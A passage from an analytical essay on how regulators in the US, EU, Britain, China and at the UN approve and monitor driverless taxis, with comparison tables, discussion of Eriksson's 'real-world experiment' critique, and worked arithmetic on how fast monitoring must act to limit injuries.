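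At the federal level, NHTSA's *Technical Translation Research* (2025) examined how 81 existing standards apply to unconventional vehicles. In September 2025 the agency announced three rulemakings to adapt requirements for gear selectors, windscreen equipment and lights to vehicles without human controls. These would remove obstacles for a taxi without a steering wheel but would not require tests of whether it detects pedestrians. From July 2026 to July 2027, NHTSA is collecting comments on new voluntary guidance that includes chapters on safety cases and remote assistance. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in Congress in February 2026, would expand the agency's authority and replace the states' separate rules with a federal framework.

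For now, states have the quicker remedy. California issues permits for testing and deployment and can suspend them, as it did with Cruise. Its regulator has also been changing what companies must report. California DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* records support for replacing reports of *disengagements* with reports of system failures that affect driving. A disengagement occurs when the automated system stops driving or a person takes over. Cautious test drivers take over often, so the number of disengagements is a poor measure of the car's performance.

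China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology decides which models may go on sale. In December 2025 it gave conditional permission to two Level 3 models, one for designated roads in Beijing and the other for designated roads in Chongqing. Mandatory national standards on vehicle cybersecurity, software updates and data recorders took effect in January 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, China's representative told the UN working party that month about a national regulation on automated driving, which is based on the draft global technical regulation but has additional and more detailed provisions. Detailed tests make assessors' decisions more consistent, but a manufacturer can tune its software to pass them.

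| Regime | Who judges the evidence | When | Main powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation 185 | National approval authority | Before sale, then from reports | Refuse or withdraw approval |
| GTR 26 | Whoever national law chooses | Depends on national law | None of its own |
| EU 2022/1426 | Authority of one member state | Before sale, then from reports | Refuse or withdraw approval, require recalls |
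| Britain | Secretary of State | Before and during use | Conditions, fines, suspension, withdrawal |
| United States | The manufacturer first, then NHTSA | Federally, mostly after deployment | Recalls and fines; states can suspend permits |
| China | Industry ministry | Before sale, with limits on use | Refuse or limit permission; the market regulator can order recalls |

Under the EU Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, most manufacturers of factory robots can assess their own products. However, an outside body must check robots whose safety functions rely on machine learning that continues to change its behaviour. The International Maritime Organization chose to start with a voluntary code for autonomous cargo ships and learn from its use, and plans a mandatory version for 2032. Ships are few enough that each one's flag state can examine it individually, which no authority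 could do for every taxi.

### Which properties the regimes examine

No regulator assesses all six properties together. A vehicle approval deals mainly with safety, and other laws cover much of the rest.

| Property | UN and EU approval | Britain | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Main subject | Main subject | Vehicle standards and defects | Main subject |
| Security | Regulation 155 | Regulation 155 | Voluntary guidance, defect powers | Mandatory standard |
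| Privacy | Data-protection law | Data-protection law | Mostly state law | Data-protection law |
| Explicability | Recorder and safety case | Also a named responsible company and incident inspectors | Crash reports and investigations | Mandatory recorder |
| Manageability | Safe stops and updates, little on remote staffing | Operator licensing | Mostly state permits | Update standard and permit conditions |
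| Liability | National law and EU product liability | Insurer-first scheme | State law | Traffic and civil law |

The gaps matter most where one property depends on another. An authority could approve the taxi's response to a dark traffic signal without asking how many people will answer its requests for help. If too few do, 200 taxis could still block a district. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission has proposed adding an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet, so the approval would cover part of manageability. The UN working papers of October 2026 contain no comparable proposal for privacy, perhaps because a vehicle authority has little reason to examine how a company handles video on its server.

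### Expertise, secrecy and commercial pressure

An engineer approving brakes can measure a stopping distance, but assessing a safety case requires judging whether the simulator is realistic, whether the scenarios are sufficient and whether the argument has gaps. According to a British paper of September 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, some requirements in UN Regulation 185 have no matching assessment instructions, and some assessment instructions have no matching requirement. Two competent authorities could therefore examine the same taxi differently. Japan has also pointed out that when a system uses one AI model for the whole driving task, assessors can see little of how it reaches a decision.

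Manufacturers know more about their systems than assessors do, and they control what they share. In *Europe is driving blind into the era of assisted driving*, the European road-safety organisation ETSC complains that reports of failures and near-collisions go to national authorities but stay closed to researchers and the public. ETSC is writing about driver assistance, but the same confidentiality would be a problem for driverless taxis. Outsiders could check Waymo's figures only because American crash reports are more open. NHTSA says it is seeking to renew that reporting for three years, with changes intended to reduce the burden on companies. Fewer trivial reports would make the data easier to use, as long as the agency still collects those that could reveal a pattern before anyone is hurt.

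Outside access can reveal what official tests miss. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests for years because their software detected when they were being tested. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy between test and road emissions by measuring exhaust gases on ordinary roads, which they could do without Volkswagen's help because exhaust leaves the car. However, nobody outside a driverless-taxi company can measure how late one of its cars detected a pedestrian.

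Commercial pressure affects the assessors as well. A manufacturer may choose the country in which it applies, and it typically pays the test company that examines its vehicle, so a demanding assessor risks losing business. In aviation, the US regulator let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 Max, and two crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. Congressional investigators later criticised the arrangement's conflicts of interest as one of several causes. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the carmakers' international association and an association of German test companies are joint secretaries of the new UN workshop on applying the automated-driving rules. Both have expertise the workshop needs, but their members benefit from approvals.

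Mutual recognition can spread one regulator's mistake to other countries. In April 2026 the Dutch authority RDW provisionally approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which the driver must watch. ETSC's *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* objected that one national decision could become policy across the EU without public deliberation, while American investigations of the system continued. Regulation 185 raises the same concern more directly, because participating countries agree to accept each other's approvals.

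The usual argument for mutual recognition, that one thorough assessment is better than 30 hurried ones, holds for brakes, which work the same way in Lyon and Lisbon. It holds less well for a taxi that has to understand local road markings, trams and police gestures. A proposal to a UN task force in April would have required an authority to notify others at least 30 days before granting an approval that covers several territories. Carmakers and their suppliers opposed compulsory notice but were willing to share documents, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A 30-day delay seems reasonable if it lets authorities in a country with trams ask whether the system was tested for them. In May, the working group's list of later tasks also included a review of mutual recognition, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

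### Eriksson's objection

Even an expert, independent assessor could not settle everything before approval, and Eriksson (2026) argues in *A Laboratory on the Road* that the EU's 2022 regulation is not designed to. He starts from three reasons the sociologist Jenna Burrell gives for why algorithms are opaque: companies keep them secret, most people lack the skills to read them, and machine learning works in ways that are hard for anyone to interpret. He adds a fourth reason, which is that new behaviour emerges when a machine interacts with an open physical environment. Inspecting the taxi's code would not reveal what happens when it meets a cyclist, a reversing lorry and another taxi at the same junction.

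Eriksson finds that regulators have responded in three ways. They restrict the system to an operational design domain (ODD), test the behaviour of the whole vehicle instead of its internal mechanisms, and rely more on road tests and surveillance after sale. The last change removes the boundary between testing and deployment. In his view, the result is a real-world experiment on the public, in which approval never resolves the uncertainty and regulators keep adjusting both the rules and the technology afterwards.

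This is hard to dispute as a description. The EU defines in-service monitoring as collecting evidence on safety performance in the field, which would be unnecessary if the approval had already supplied that evidence. FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), a response from the international motoring federation, similarly calls the UN rules a beginning and not the "definitive validation" of the technology. However, Eriksson analyses how a regulation distributes uncertainty and responsibility, and does not establish that the experiment is more dangerous than human driving.

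Supporters of staged deployment would answer that no available alternative removes the uncertainty. No test track can supply enough miles to demonstrate a low death rate, so regulators who waited for complete evidence would never approve a system, and human drivers would go on killing people. A small fleet on easy streets exposes fewer people to risk and produces the evidence for the next decision. Waymo expanded in roughly this way, and its injury record is far better than that of human drivers. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes monitoring as a way to get an early indication that a vehicle behaves differently from the one that passed the assessment, including after a software update.

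But Cruise also expanded in stages, and it then left the worst part of its San Francisco collision out of its first written reports. Staged expansion and reporting are therefore not enough by themselves. The reply also does not answer Eriksson's point about consent, because a pedestrian cannot leave an experiment that covers her own street.

### What would make monitoring a safeguard

If approval is partly an experiment, regulators could borrow from medicine, where trials have a written protocol, rules for stopping early and often an independent committee that sees the data. The most important figure is the time between the first sign of trouble and the moment the fleet changes its behaviour. During that time,

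expected injuries = injuries per mile × miles driven per day × days of delay.

Suppose a new fault seriously injures one person per million miles, and each taxi drives 150 miles a day. If the authority takes 60 days to restrict the fleet, 50 taxis would injure 0.45 people on average and 2,000 taxis would injure 18. Restricting the larger fleet within two days would reduce its average to 0.6. An authority should therefore let a fleet grow only as the authority gets faster at detecting faults and acting on them.

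Near misses can reveal a fault sooner than injuries. If a fault causes 50 near misses for every injury, the 50-taxi fleet will have a near miss about every three days, but its first injury only after more than four months on average. In October 2026 the European Commission gave the UN working group a paper describing a test of two such warning signs, the distance to the vehicle ahead and the time left before a collision, on American records of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. GlobalAutoRegs reports a score of 0.883 for distance and 0.832 for time. The score is the probability that the measure ranks a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving, so 0.5 would be no better than chance.

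These are good scores, but crashes are so rare that most alarms would be false. Suppose a threshold catches 80% of crashes and also flags 20% of normal stretches, and there is one crash per 100,000 stretches. Only about one alarm in 25,000 would involve a crash. That makes the measure useless for judging a single moment, but it can still help compare releases, because a rise in the share of flagged stretches from 20% to 25% after an update would show up within days. The records also come from human drivers, and an autonomous vehicle may crash without following another vehicle too closely.

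The manufacturer should agree the indicators and thresholds with the authority before launch, so that poor results cannot influence the choice. It should report near misses together with mileage by place and software version. A body that does not depend on the manufacturer for fees should be able to inspect raw recordings, including a random sample from journeys on which the company reported nothing. Otherwise the authority learns only about failures that the taxi or its owner detected. The public should at least see totals and the reasons for any restriction.

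The authority also needs powers short of withdrawal. If it can only ban the whole fleet, it will hesitate to act over two near misses. An order to keep off unlit streets in the rain costs the company little and can take effect the same evening, provided that the fleet is manageable enough for the company to carry it out.

Europe does not have such a system yet. Connected Automated Driving's *After-deployment continuous assessment of Automated Driving Systems* describes in-use safety assessment as "conceptual, not yet operational", and CERTAIN, a project funded by the European Commission, is working on the requirements for one. The main limit on a fleet's growth is the cap of 1,500 registrations per vehicle type a year, which still applies to driverless taxis. This cap is loose, since 1,500 taxis with the invented fault, each driving 150 miles a day, would seriously injure somebody every four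 or five days.
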